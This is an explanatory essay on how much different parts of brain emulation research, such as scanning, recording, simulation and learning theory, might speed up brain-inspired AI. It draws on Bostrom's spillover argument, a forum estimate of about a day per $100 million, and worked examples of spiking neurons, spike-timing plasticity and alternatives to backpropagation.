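# Which parts of brain emulation research would most speed up brain-inspired AI

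## Brain emulation, its four components and the worry about spillover

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way to build a computer model of a particular brain, accurate enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and work on far smaller brains is incomplete. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford University, set out the technical case in a 2008 roadmap. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, still quotes the roadmap's definition: "the possible future one-to-one modeling of the function of the human brain."

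Emulation research can also help AI developers who have no interest in copying anyone's brain. If a laboratory works out how a patch of brain tissue learns to recognize objects, as a step toward copying that tissue, AI developers could use the finding too. Some parts of emulation research probably help AI much more than others, so people who want emulation but fear faster AI progress have a reason to find out which.

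### Emulation, brain-inspired AI and neuromorphic hardware

A brain works mostly through neurons, cells that collect signals from other cells and, when the input is strong enough, send a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike affects the next neuron at a synapse, a junction where the sending cell usually releases a chemical that excites or inhibits the receiving one. Synapses vary in strength and become stronger or weaker with experience, which is how neuroscientists think a brain does much of its learning. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain or brain region and the synapses that join them.

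Bostrom's 2014 article in The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, describes the usual plan for emulating a brain. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and image them with an array of microscopes. Software would trace the wiring from the images. Engineers would then combine that map with models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a large enough computer. Bostrom thought this would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

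*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a model that matches the outputs of the original by any means, and an emulation as one that matches them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Its example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the diarist would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. According to the report's web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a minimal brain emulation has to include nearly all of the brain's neurons, follow an accurate connectome, distinguish types of cell, and run on the timescale of spikes.

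Brain-inspired AI has no such floor. It borrows principles or structures from brains without copying any individual brain, so its builders can take only what is useful. Bostrom's article lists some principles that people already knew in 2014, including that the brain is a neural network, that it learns partly from reward, and that it processes perceptions in a hierarchy. He suggested that a few more discoveries of that kind might let somebody build a generally intelligent machine without getting the biological details right. Bostrom and other earlier writers call this "neuromorphic AI", which is easily confused with neuromorphic hardware, meaning chips whose circuits imitate neurons. The two are independent, since an engineer can run a brain-inspired program on an ordinary graphics processor or use a neuromorphic chip for a task that has little to do with how brains think.

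### The four components

Emulation research divides into four kinds of work:

- Scanning and connectomics produce the connectome, and with some newer methods also labels for the molecules found at each synapse.
- Neural recording produces measurements of living neurons over time.
- Simulation engineering produces the software and hardware that run models of many neurons.
- Computational theory produces an account of what neurons and circuits compute and how they learn, stated well enough for someone to program it.

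The components depend on one another. A connectome shows which neurons connect but not how strongly each one responds, so modelers use recordings to set the missing values. They then check the model's predictions against recordings they did not use to build it. Scanning at the resolution of synapses destroys the brain, so anyone who wants activity and wiring from the same animal has to record first. Zanichelli and colleagues describe such paired datasets as exceptionally rare.

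Zanichelli and colleagues list three capabilities rather than the four components above: recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and modeling the brain and connecting the model to a body. This grouping works well for measuring progress toward emulation, but it hides a difference that matters for spillover, because the third capability includes both an engineering problem and a scientific one. The engineering problem is that memory capacity and the speed of connections between processors now limit simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain more than raw processing power does. The scientific problem is that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, or how to infer what a circuit does from its structure alone.

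It makes sense to treat simulation engineering and computational theory separately, because solving the problems in each is unlikely to speed up brain-inspired AI by the same amount. Better simulation engineering would give researchers a better machine for running models of neurons, which may or may not suit the networks that AI companies use. A solution to the theoretical problem could be a learning rule short enough to fit on a page and available to everyone.

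### How far emulation has come, animal by animal

Almost all progress so far has been in small animals. The figures below, from Zanichelli and colleagues, describe the field as of 2025. The recording column gives the largest share or number of neurons that researchers have recorded at once.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Recording | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About ten complete connectomes | About 50% of neurons | Reproduce basic behaviors in a simulated body |
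| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Several whole-brain scans, with proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain | Predict activity in a circuit for eye movement |
| Fruit fly (adult) | About 140,000 | Complete for a female brain and a male central nervous system | Tens of thousands of neurons | Span the whole brain and predict responses in feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimeter of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million neurons, all in the cortex | Detailed cortical circuits, as proof of concept |
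| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimeter of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | Very small regions, in patients | Human-scale runs with simplified neurons, as feasibility tests |

Even the better entries have limitations. The whole-brain recordings in fish and worms mostly track calcium, which rises and falls too slowly to show individual spikes in many types of neuron. The recordings last minutes or hours, and the animal's head is usually clamped. In the human sample, people had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues scored published brain models on ten dimensions, such as accuracy of wiring and capacity to learn, and no model did well on all of them.

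Biologists published the roundworm's connectome in 1986, but four decades later there is still no faithful emulation of the worm, which has only about 300 neurons. The wiring diagram was clearly not enough. It lacked most of the molecular detail that determines how strong a synapse is or how readily a neuron fires, and it came with no recordings of neural activity. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who worries that a connectome by itself would reveal how a brain works, but a roundworm is a poor place to look for the principles behind human intelligence.

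The table also shows wiring maps advancing faster than recordings, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect the gap to last. A laboratory can preserve a mouse brain and spend years imaging it, whereas recording requires a living brain, and physics limits how many cells any instrument can follow there. They propose learning the relation between structure and function in worms, flies and fish, where researchers can measure both, and then applying it to mammal brains for which only the structure is available. That plan depends heavily on a general method for reading function from structure, and such a method could also be useful outside emulation.

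Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goals of brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighboring areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. Far more people build AI, so they are in a position to use published emulation research faster than the emulation researchers can.

### Bostrom's argument

The best-known statement of the worry is in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which compares several routes to machines that far exceed human intelligence, including AI that programmers design from first principles, brain-inspired AI, and whole brain emulation. Someone who thinks AI will be very hard to control might want to promote emulation as the less risky path. Bostrom argues that promoting emulation might not produce it.

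Brain emulation and brain-inspired AI draw on the same research, but brain-inspired AI needs less of it. Researchers could build a brain-inspired system once they had extracted enough of the brain's principles, whereas a complete emulation requires every component to work at once, at high fidelity, for a whole brain. Partial success at emulation may therefore be enough for brain-inspired AI. In The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that emulation efforts would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they yielded even a crude and distorted human-like mind.

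Bostrom also thought that brain-inspired AI was probably the least safe of the three routes, because imitation can take the place of understanding. He compared this to a student who copies a classmate's exam answers and learns less than one who works them out. Programmers who start from first principles must understand their design to make it work, but those who borrow from biology may build a working machine that they cannot explain. Emulation also involves copying, but an emulation might inherit human motives, while a machine made of parts from many places would not. Bostrom meant only that brain-inspired AI was less safe on average, and allowed that some designs from first principles would be more dangerous than some brain-inspired ones.

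The claim about order has held up better than the claim about safety. In 2014 it was reasonable to compare brain-inspired AI with a mathematical alternative whose designers could prove theorems about its behavior. Since then, the dominant form of AI has become very large neural networks that learn from data, and their makers do not understand them in that way. If mainstream AI is already opaque, borrowing more from the brain sacrifices less understanding than Bostrom supposed. It could still bring powerful AI sooner, and that part of the worry does not depend on which kind of AI is safer.

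Bostrom also did not think that developing emulation first would make humanity safe. Emulations could be as selfish and cruel as the people they were copied from. AI would remain possible afterwards and would eventually be the stronger technology, so humanity would face a second dangerous transition. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to this part of the book, summarizes the demanding conditions under which promoting emulation looks better. One has to be pessimistic about humans controlling AI and inclined to expect emulation and AI at around the same time. One also has to be fairly relaxed about brain-inspired AI, a second transition and a world of several competing powers, and should want superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

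### Changing the order of arrival

All of this assumes that somebody can influence which technology comes first. The policy of speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones is called differential technological development. Bostrom argued that even if every important technology arrives eventually, it matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and funding can change all of these. He was responding to the common objection that steering research is futile because anything that can be invented will be. Only relative speed makes a difference, since accelerating every process in the world equally would lead to the same outcome sooner.

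Emulation once looked like an obvious technology to accelerate. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI*, reported an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority of participants thought emulation would provide a safer route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Salamon gave three reasons why it might. Psychologists already know a good deal about human minds, which would help in choosing whom to emulate and in designing institutions for them. Emulations could run fast and in many copies, which would help them monitor later, less human systems. They could also do a lot of thinking per unit of computing power, which would favor careful theory over brute force in designing those systems.

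These benefits all begin once emulations exist. The workshop that followed the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, paid more attention to what would happen before then. The Singularity Institute, a research nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, organized the workshop. Participants gave a roughly 14% chance of a good outcome if AI designed from scratch came first. Still, their collective best guess was that humanity should not accelerate technology related to emulation. The tie-breaking reason was that they thought work on emulation would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, leaving less time to prepare and lowering the chance of success. They also thought that brain-inspired AI was likely to arrive before emulation.

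This is weak evidence because it records the guesses of a small group, and the workshop's own report acknowledges many shortcomings in how the workshop collected them. The need for a tiebreaker also suggests that the other considerations were roughly balanced.

Readers questioned the report's reasoning when the institute posted it online. One doubted that brain-inspired AI would come first, arguing that knowing how to model a neuron gets you about as far toward a mind as knowing how to make a transistor. Another replied that the comparison fails because evolution has already shaped neurons into parts for an intelligent system, and we have a working example to study. Some subsystems of the brain are also simpler than others, so people will probably be able to simulate them long before the whole brain. Much of the case for worrying about spillover depends on that reply being right.

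A commenter pointed out that an argument from timing should count equally against speeding up ordinary AI, and the institute's representative agreed. The representative also agreed with the commenter that some sub-topics within emulation might still deserve acceleration, just as the institute favored certain topics within AI. The commenter then suggested looking for the emulation topics that contribute least to brain-inspired AI, guessed that there would be more of them than there were safe topics in AI itself, and asked whether anyone was working on the question. Later writers have disagreed about the answer. Some single out particular tools, such as neural probes, while others hold that all emulation research is harmful.

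## What counts as spillover and how to estimate it

Capabilities spillover is the amount by which research meant for emulation speeds up AI that is not an emulation. Deciding which parts of emulation research are safe to accelerate requires estimating this harm. The easiest unit is time. If a project causes AI of a given ability to arrive in March instead of April, its spillover is one month.

This definition compares a world where the project happens to one where it doesn't. A finding that AI developers use heavily may still have sped them up very little, because they would soon have worked it out themselves or another neuroscience laboratory would have published it. Suppose an emulation project publishes a useful learning rule in 2028 that an AI company would otherwise have discovered in 2029. The spillover is the benefit of having that rule one year earlier, which may be only a few weeks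 of overall progress.

Temporal difference learning shows that a finding about the brain can resemble an AI algorithm without having produced spillover. In this method, a program learns to predict future reward by adjusting each prediction toward the one that follows it. Gershman (2024) recounts in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* that computer scientists had worked out the method's logic by 1988. Evidence that dopamine neurons behave similarly came in the 1990s. Had the dopamine finding come first, it might have given AI one of its most important algorithms.

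Research can also help brain-inspired AI without bringing powerful AI much closer. A brain-inspired system that matched a 2024 language model would be a remarkable scientific result, but it would hardly change when more powerful AI arrives unless it was much cheaper to train or had more room to improve. Spillover therefore depends on how capable other AI systems are at the time.

### The baseline in late 2026

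AI is advancing quickly in late 2026, and little of the advance comes from neuroscience. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful accounting. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from a small model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the innovations they tested this way cut computation by less than a factor of ten.

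Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the rest to two changes, neither of which came from a neuroscience laboratory. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, with the transformer, which processes a whole passage in parallel. They also learned to train on more data relative to model size. Extrapolating from small experiments, the researchers attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes.

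That accounting stops in 2023. The evidence for the years since is mostly testimony, and it conflicts. *The brain as a blueprint*, a survey of brain-inspired learning methods from November 2025, credits neuroscience with enabling "in large part" the advances of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) also argues for borrowing more from the brain, but says the flow of new ideas from neuroscience has diminished in recent years, while developers raced to use more computing power and data. The second account is more convincing, since an advocate of neuroscience has little reason to understate its influence. The two accounts are also partly compatible, because the established principles that *The brain as a blueprint* mentions are old and basic, such as network architectures, and it says many recent discoveries have yet to reach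 AI researchers. Ideas that AI borrowed in the 1950s do not count as spillover from a grant made in 2026.

Rapid progress elsewhere in AI affects spillover in two opposing ways. It shortens the time before developers would find an idea on their own, which makes an early hint from neuroscience less valuable. It also means more people and computers are available to use the hint once somebody publishes it.

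### Absolute spillover and the spillover ratio

The spillover ratio is how much a project speeds up brain-inspired AI divided by how much it speeds up emulation. For example, a hypothetical grant that advances emulation by 10 weeks and brain-inspired AI by 1 week has a ratio of 0.1, while one that advances both by 4 weeks has a ratio of 1.

The spillover ratio matters to a funder who wants emulation but considers faster AI a drawback. Suppose a grant advances emulation by *E* weeks and AI by *S* weeks, and the funder would accept up to *v* weeks of faster AI for each week of faster emulation. The grant is worthwhile to that funder if its spillover ratio, *S/E*, is less than *v*. Grant A is therefore worthwhile if the funder would accept more than a tenth of a week of faster AI per week of faster emulation, and Grant B only if the funder would accept more than a full week.

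Research with a low spillover ratio can still do a lot of harm. Ten grants like A would advance emulation by 100 weeks and brain-inspired AI by 10. Their combined ratio would still be 0.1, but their absolute spillover would be two and a half times Grant B's. Someone who thinks AI is already arriving dangerously fast, and that even ten weeks matter, needs to count the total weeks of spillover. Conversely, a small project that advances both technologies by an hour has the same ratio as Grant B but does negligible harm.

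A funder who cares only about which technology arrives first should compare how much a grant speeds up emulation with how much it speeds up brain-inspired AI. Grant A gives emulation a relative gain of 9 weeks, while Grant B speeds up both equally. If emulation is decades behind, even the 9 weeks won't change which arrives first.

The ratio is also unreliable for projects that barely advance emulation, because its denominator is close to zero. A small error in estimating how much a dataset helps emulation could make the dataset look excellent or terrible.

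### How emulation research reaches AI developers

Algorithms are the most direct channel for spillover, because any programmer can try a rule by which neurons learn the day it is published. But the value of a rule is hard to judge from a small test. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation, from about eightfold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a more demanding one. Other improvements gave about the same benefit at every size they tested. A learning rule that looks mildly useful on a university's computers could therefore be either much more useful or about equally useful to a large AI company.

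Emulation projects also produce data, such as recordings and wiring maps, which AI developers can search for ideas or use to train models. Gershman argues that researchers can't read computational principles directly off measurements. They need a theory to tell which details matter, and the theories have usually come from outside biology, as information theory did. If that is right, data should help AI more slowly than a finished algorithm does. It might still help AI developers sooner than it helps biologists, because AI developers have plenty of computational theories to try.

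Tools such as microscopes and probes mostly help AI indirectly, by letting other neuroscientists make discoveries that AI developers can use. Hardware can help more directly if a chip built to run model neurons also runs AI well. *The brain as a blueprint* predicts that conventional computers will eventually hold back algorithms that learn through spikes, and presents neuromorphic hardware as a way to avoid this limit and save energy. This matters for spillover only if such algorithms turn out to be worth running.

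Secrecy does not stop spillover through trained people. A researcher who spends five years modeling circuits for an emulation project can join an AI company and bring practical knowledge that never appeared in a paper.

The last channel is proof that something can be done. Hassabis et al. (2017), in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, call the human brain "the only existing proof that such an intelligence is even possible". Everyone already has that proof, so it adds nothing to the spillover of a new project. A working model of a patch of cortex that learned unfamiliar tasks from a few examples would be a new proof, and competitors would know that the goal was reachable even if the builders kept the method secret. Gershman suggests that neuroscience can also support algorithms that engineers have already invented, because later evidence of one in the brain gives the engineers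 some reason to think they are on the right track.

### An estimate of about a day

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* explicitly estimates absolute spillover. djbinder posted the memo on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, and GreaterWrong's *Whole Brain Emulation* page lists it under April 28, 2026. The estimate is in an appendix that djbinder describes as rough and mostly the work of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

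The calculation estimates the spillover from spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI exists. It multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress by the share of a year's relevant neuroscience that $100 million would pay for. "Relevant" covers research on how nervous systems compute, including connectomics and cell biophysics, and excludes most research on disease.

| | Low | Central | High |
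|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Share of a year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Product | 0.05% | 0.21% | 1% |
| Speed-up of AI | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The last row is the product times one year. djbinder's table gives the speed-up "per year of AI timeline", but by djbinder's own reasoning a single $100 million grant would produce the same total speed-up whether AGI were one year away or ten. A longer wait leaves more AI progress for neuroscience to contribute to, but it also makes $100 million a smaller share of all the neuroscience done in the meantime, and the two effects cancel. The central estimate for a single grant is therefore 0.8 days in total. A funder would have to spend $100 million every year for ten years to reach 8 days.

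Most of the argument depends on neuroscience's share of AI progress. To estimate it, djbinder sorted 20 deep learning innovations by how much neuroscience influenced them. The influence was "strong" if neuroscience directly caused the innovation, and "weak" if there was a connection but engineers or mathematicians would plausibly have come up with the innovation without it.

| Influence | Innovations |
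|---|---|
| Strong | Neural network concept (1958), convolutional networks (1989) |
| Weak | Temporal difference learning (1988), recurrent networks (1990), experience replay (1992), ReLU (2011), attention mechanism (2014) |
| None: network designs | Transformers (2017), LSTMs (1997), mixture of experts (2017), residual connections (2015) |
| None: training methods | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (2022), backpropagation (1986), batch normalization (2015), dropout (2012), the Adam optimizer (2014) |
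| None: other | Diffusion models (2020), generative adversarial networks (2014), word embeddings (2013), scaling laws (2020) |

The more recent of the two strong cases dates from 1989. Counting generously, djbinder gets a share of about 20% over the whole history, about 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. Spending also suggests a low share. The world spends perhaps $100–200 billion a year on AI research and development and $2–4 billion on relevant neuroscience. If neuroscience contributed far more than its share of the money, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not paying for more of it. The central estimate of 3% is an average over possibilities, and djbinder thinks the most likely value is zero.

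Even the convolutional network, the usual example of AI learning from the brain, is only loosely based on it. These networks recognize images by applying the same small detector at every position. They descend from a 1980 design by Kunihiko Fukushima, which drew on recordings that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had made in visual cortex. Gershman went back to those recordings and found that the cells differed in shape, and that the patch of the visual field each responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. Using identical detectors therefore contradicted the biology, but it made the networks practical because it greatly reduced the number of values they had to learn. The design used a rough idea from a few recordings and did not need the detail that emulation would require.

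An average can hide a rare event, so djbinder also considers a model in which AI might stall because it lacks something fundamental about how brains compute, and neuroscience would be the fastest way to find it. If the chance of such a discovery is 20% per decade and it would speed AI up by five years, the expected gain is one year per decade, or 10%. This is the high value for neuroscience's share in the first table, which djbinder calls generous. Multiplying it by the central value of 7% for the grant's share of a year's research gives a speedup of about two and a half days.

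Those days are an average over two very different outcomes. On the same assumptions, the grant has about a 1 in 700 chance of bringing AI forward by five years, and otherwise has no effect. The model also assumes that AI progress stalls first. If AGI were only three years away on the current path, no discovery could bring it five years closer.

### Problems with the estimate

The amount of relevant neuroscience is uncertain enough to change the estimate severalfold. The 5–10% in the table implies spending of $1–2 billion a year, although djbinder uses $2–4 billion for the same kind of research when comparing it with AI spending. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives only about $0.5 billion a year for all basic neuroscience worldwide. At $4 billion the central estimate falls to about a quarter of a day, and at $0.5 billion it rises to just over two days. All of these estimates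 are small, so the disagreement over spending matters less than it first appears.

The evidence for neuroscience's share of AI progress has other weaknesses. Rivals can use the published results of any basic neuroscience a company pays for, so one would expect companies to spend little on it even if it were valuable. Counting innovations gives each one equal weight, but Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes accounted for most of the gains they could explain. The categories also depend on where one innovation ends and the next begins. djbinder lists the attention mechanism as a weak case and the transformer as no influence at all, although the transformer is built around attention. A table of where ideas came from also leaves out confirmation, in which neuroscience helps developers choose among their own ideas.

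Averaging is the bigger problem for comparing parts of emulation research. The calculation assigns the same spillover to every dollar, whether it is spent on a microscope or on learning rules, so it cannot rank the components. Suppose, for illustration, that relevant neuroscience costs $1.5 billion a year and that all the transfer to AI comes from the $150 million spent on how neurons learn. A $100 million grant for that work would then speed AI up by about 7 days, and the same grant for anything else would have no effect. The average of about 0.7 days would be wrong in both cases.

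The method also assumes that future neuroscience will help AI about as much as past neuroscience did. Someone who thinks emulation research is dangerous can accept the whole history and still reject this assumption, arguing that AI took little from neuroscience because neuroscientists did not yet know enough to offer much. A project close to emulating a human would need working models of how neurons respond and how they change over hours and days, since without models of those changes the emulation could not learn or form lasting memories. No past neuroscience project has had such models, so the historical rate of transfer is weak evidence of what AI developers would do with them.

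This reply is correct about a successful project, but most projects will not come close to success. If $100 million had one chance in a thousand of getting a project close to emulation, and getting there would bring AI forward by five years, the expected spillover would be just under two days, about the same as djbinder's figure. That number is small largely because the money will probably achieve little, so it shouldn't reassure a funder who expects to succeed. For the same reason, djbinder's separate cost-effectiveness estimate finds little benefit from a grant of that size. The reply doesn't help rank the components either, because it implies that a nearly complete emulation would contain something AI developers want but doesn't identify which line of research would have supplied it.

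## Theories of how neurons compute and learn

Most writers who worry about spillover expect it to come mainly from computational theory, but some parts of that theory would be much more useful to AI developers than others. Equations for when a neuron fires would add little, because they have been in textbooks for decades. No one has yet explained how the cortex learns so much from so few examples, so developers would learn something new from an explanation.

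### How a neuron responds to its inputs

Forward dynamics are how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds to seconds, given its present state. Neuroscientists understand this part of theory best. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of how neural networks compute and learn, give the most common simple model that keeps track of time, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

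τ × d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *E*) + *R* × *I*

Here *V* is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, *E* is its resting value, *I* is the incoming current, *R* is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how fast charge leaks away. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and *V* drops back. Take a neuron that rests at −70 millivolts, with a threshold of −50 and a τ of 20 milliseconds. A steady input with *R* × *I* equal to 15 millivolts raises *V* only to −55, so the neuron never spikes. An input of 25 millivolts would eventually raise *V* to −45, so the neuron crosses the threshold after about 32 milliseconds, spikes and starts again.

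An emulation needs a model like this for every type of neuron, with the right parameter values, and nobody has settled how much detail is enough. The equation treats the neuron as a single point, but real neurons in the cortex receive input across branching fibers called dendrites, and separate branches can do some processing before their signals combine.

AI developers have already tried spiking neurons on large tasks. QKFormer, a spiking network that Al Mubasher and Awad describe, correctly classifies 85.65% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. It is about as accurate as a modest transformer of similar size. Its builders trained it much as they would an ordinary network, so the spikes changed how it computes but not how it learns. Better models of forward dynamics would help emulation a great deal, but this evidence suggests they would do little for mainstream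 AI.

### How synapses change with experience

Update rules describe how neurons and synapses change with experience over minutes to days. An emulation without them could not form lasting memories.

Neuroscientists have measured the rules for how synapses change mostly in cultured neurons and slices of brain tissue, by stimulating two connected neurons on a schedule and observing how the synapse between them changes. Nobody knows how well the results carry over to the irregular activity of a living brain. To find out, researchers would have to follow many synapses for days in an intact brain, but the methods that can map every synapse destroy the tissue. The rules are also sensitive to chemistry. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, and so does lost sleep. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might start out as a good copy and drift away from the original.

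Emulation needs the general form of the learning rule, the constants for each type of synapse, and the effects of hormones and sleep. An AI developer needs only one rule that learns well, even if real synapses don't follow it exactly. Research on the constants, hormones and sleep probably has a much lower spillover ratio than research that discovers the form of the rule.

### Spike timing and backpropagation compared

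The best-known rule from real neurons is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP. If the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, it may have helped cause the spike, and the synapse grows stronger. If it fires just after, it cannot have helped, and the synapse grows weaker. Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo characterized the effect in 1998 in cultured neurons from the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The two spikes have to fall within roughly 20 milliseconds of each other for the synapse to strengthen. Modelers usually write the rule like this, where Δ*t* is the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's:

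- If Δ*t* is positive, the weight changes by *A*₊ × e^(−Δ*t*/τ).
- If Δ*t* is negative, the weight changes by −*A*₋ × e^(−|Δ*t*|/τ).

Suppose a synapse has a weight of 0.500, with *A*₊ = 0.010, *A*₋ = 0.012 and τ = 20 milliseconds. The sending neuron fires, and the receiving neuron fires 10 milliseconds later. The weight rises by 0.010 × e^(−0.5), or 0.0061, to 0.5061. If the spikes had come in the opposite order, the weight would have fallen by 0.0073 to 0.4927. If the receiving neuron had fired 40 milliseconds after the sending neuron instead of 10, the weight would have risen by only 0.0014.

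Everything in that calculation is available at the synapse. Nothing in it depends on whether the network as a whole did the right thing.

Backpropagation, the method behind most of today's AI, starts from the mistake. Take a chain of two connections. An input of 1 passes through a weight of 0.5 to a middle unit, whose value is therefore 0.5, and then through a weight of 0.8 to an output of 0.4. The correct output is 1, so the error is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to it:

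- For the second weight, it multiplies the error by the middle unit's value: −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.30.
- For the first weight, it multiplies the error by the second weight and the input: −0.6 × 0.8 × 1 = −0.48.

Each weight then moves a small step in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.548 and 0.83, and the output rises from 0.40 to about 0.45.

The correction to the first weight used the value of the second weight, and it is hard to see how one synapse could have access to the strength of another further along. Another difficulty, raised in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026), is that backpropagation needs a separate backward pass after the forward one, while brain circuits run continuously with no clear division between use and learning. Still, backpropagation works so well because its corrections use information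 from elsewhere in the network. STDP would have changed both weights according to spike timing, whether the output was right or wrong. Working out which connections deserve credit or blame for a result is called the credit assignment problem, and STDP alone doesn't solve it in a deep network.

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) can learn simple tasks. Al Mubasher and Awad report that in 2015 Peter Diehl and Matthew Cook used it to train 6,400 excitatory neurons on the MNIST dataset, and the network classified 95% of the handwritten digits correctly. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) suggests that rules based on correlation fall short on this task because they cannot strengthen connections from the edges of digits, which best tell one digit from another. The central pixels are less useful because many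 digits share them.

Brains probably add a further signal. In models called three-factor rules, a coincidence of spikes leaves a temporary trace at the synapse, and a chemical such as dopamine, released widely when something good happens, then turns the trace into a lasting change. *Diffusing Blame* (2026) credits Eugene Izhikevich with showing in 2007 that this arrangement can connect an action to a later reward. It adds that nobody has demonstrated such rules in deep networks on the standard tests of continuous control, in which a program must make smooth adjustments instead of choosing from a short list of moves.

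### What whole circuits compute

Above the level of synapses, there are many theories of what a whole circuit or region does, but few are settled. According to predictive coding, a leading proposal, each level of the visual cortex predicts the activity of the level below and uses the errors to correct itself. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on an August 2025 workshop, treats the hippocampus as a fast associative memory and the cerebellum as a predictor that smooths out disturbances. It suggests building modules with both functions into AI.

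Nobody can copy every molecule in a brain, and a theory of what a circuit does would be the best guide to which details an emulation needs. In principle, an emulation could work without circuit theory, since a faithful copy of the parts would compute whatever the original computes. AI developers would probably want circuit theory more than any other part of neural theory, because they could implement a circuit's algorithm, while much of the rest describes components.

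### Does a brain's learning algorithm work elsewhere?

The argument that theories of how neurons learn would greatly speed up AI has three premises. A learning algorithm works outside the brain it came from, it is very easy to copy once published, and it would improve AI at things people still do better, such as learning continually and learning from few examples. A wiring diagram or a microscope meets these conditions much less well. If all three premises hold, one good theory paper could do more for AI than years of brain scanning.

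Recent work supports the first premise better than earlier work did. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) reports a network trained using local information that nearly matched the result of backpropagation. In a predictive coding network, a unit's value can differ from what the layer below predicts for it. The network's "energy" is half the sum of the squared differences. The program first lets the network settle on an answer, then nudges the output toward the correct one and lets the network settle again.

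The two-connection chain shows why this works. A nudge of strength 0.01 toward the correct output raises the middle unit by about 0.0047. Dividing that shift by the strength of the nudge gives 0.47, close to 0.48, the size of the correction that backpropagation computed for the first weight. Information about the output error reaches the middle unit as the network settles, so the first synapse needs only its own input and the mismatch at the neuron it feeds to update.

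Kerjan and colleagues trained a ten-layer network this way on full-size ImageNet, which nobody had done before with either predictive coding or equilibrium propagation. The right category was among the network's top five predictions for 86.8% of test images, compared with 87.8% for the same network trained by backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad collect similar results for methods that send errors backward through separate feedback connections instead of reusing the forward weights. The table shows how often each network's top prediction on ImageNet was right.

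| Learning rule | Network | With this rule | With backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Mirror | ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Kolen–Pollack | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 77.1% |
| Product feedback alignment (better version) | ResNet-18 | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Equilibrium propagation | VGG10 | 66.2% | 67.7% |

All of these methods come close to backpropagation's performance, but none exceeds it. They approximate the corrections that backpropagation computes, so matching it is about the best we should expect. In equilibrium propagation, the approximation becomes exact as the nudge shrinks to zero. Plain feedback alignment uses a much cruder approximation, sending errors back through fixed random connections, and reaches only about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet.

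Learning rules closer to what experimenters see at real synapses do worse. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) tests a local Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories and smaller pictures, the network's first guess was right 42.3% of the time. That is much better than an earlier local method with a similar network, but below the 55.3% that Kerjan and colleagues list for a 2025 predictive coding network. Forward-Forward, which trains each layer on its own goal, also looks less promising than it did. *The Price of Locality* (2026) tries to explain why it underperforms backpropagation, and *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026) concludes that tests on artificial data overstated its performance.

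Getting better at a task can even make a network less like a brain. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) compares image networks with brain scans of people looking at pictures. Training on labeled images made every network less like the first stage of the human visual cortex. Backpropagation reduced the resemblance most, while predictive coding and STDP preserved considerably more of it. Emulation researchers would care about that difference, but an AI company that only wants to classify images correctly would not.

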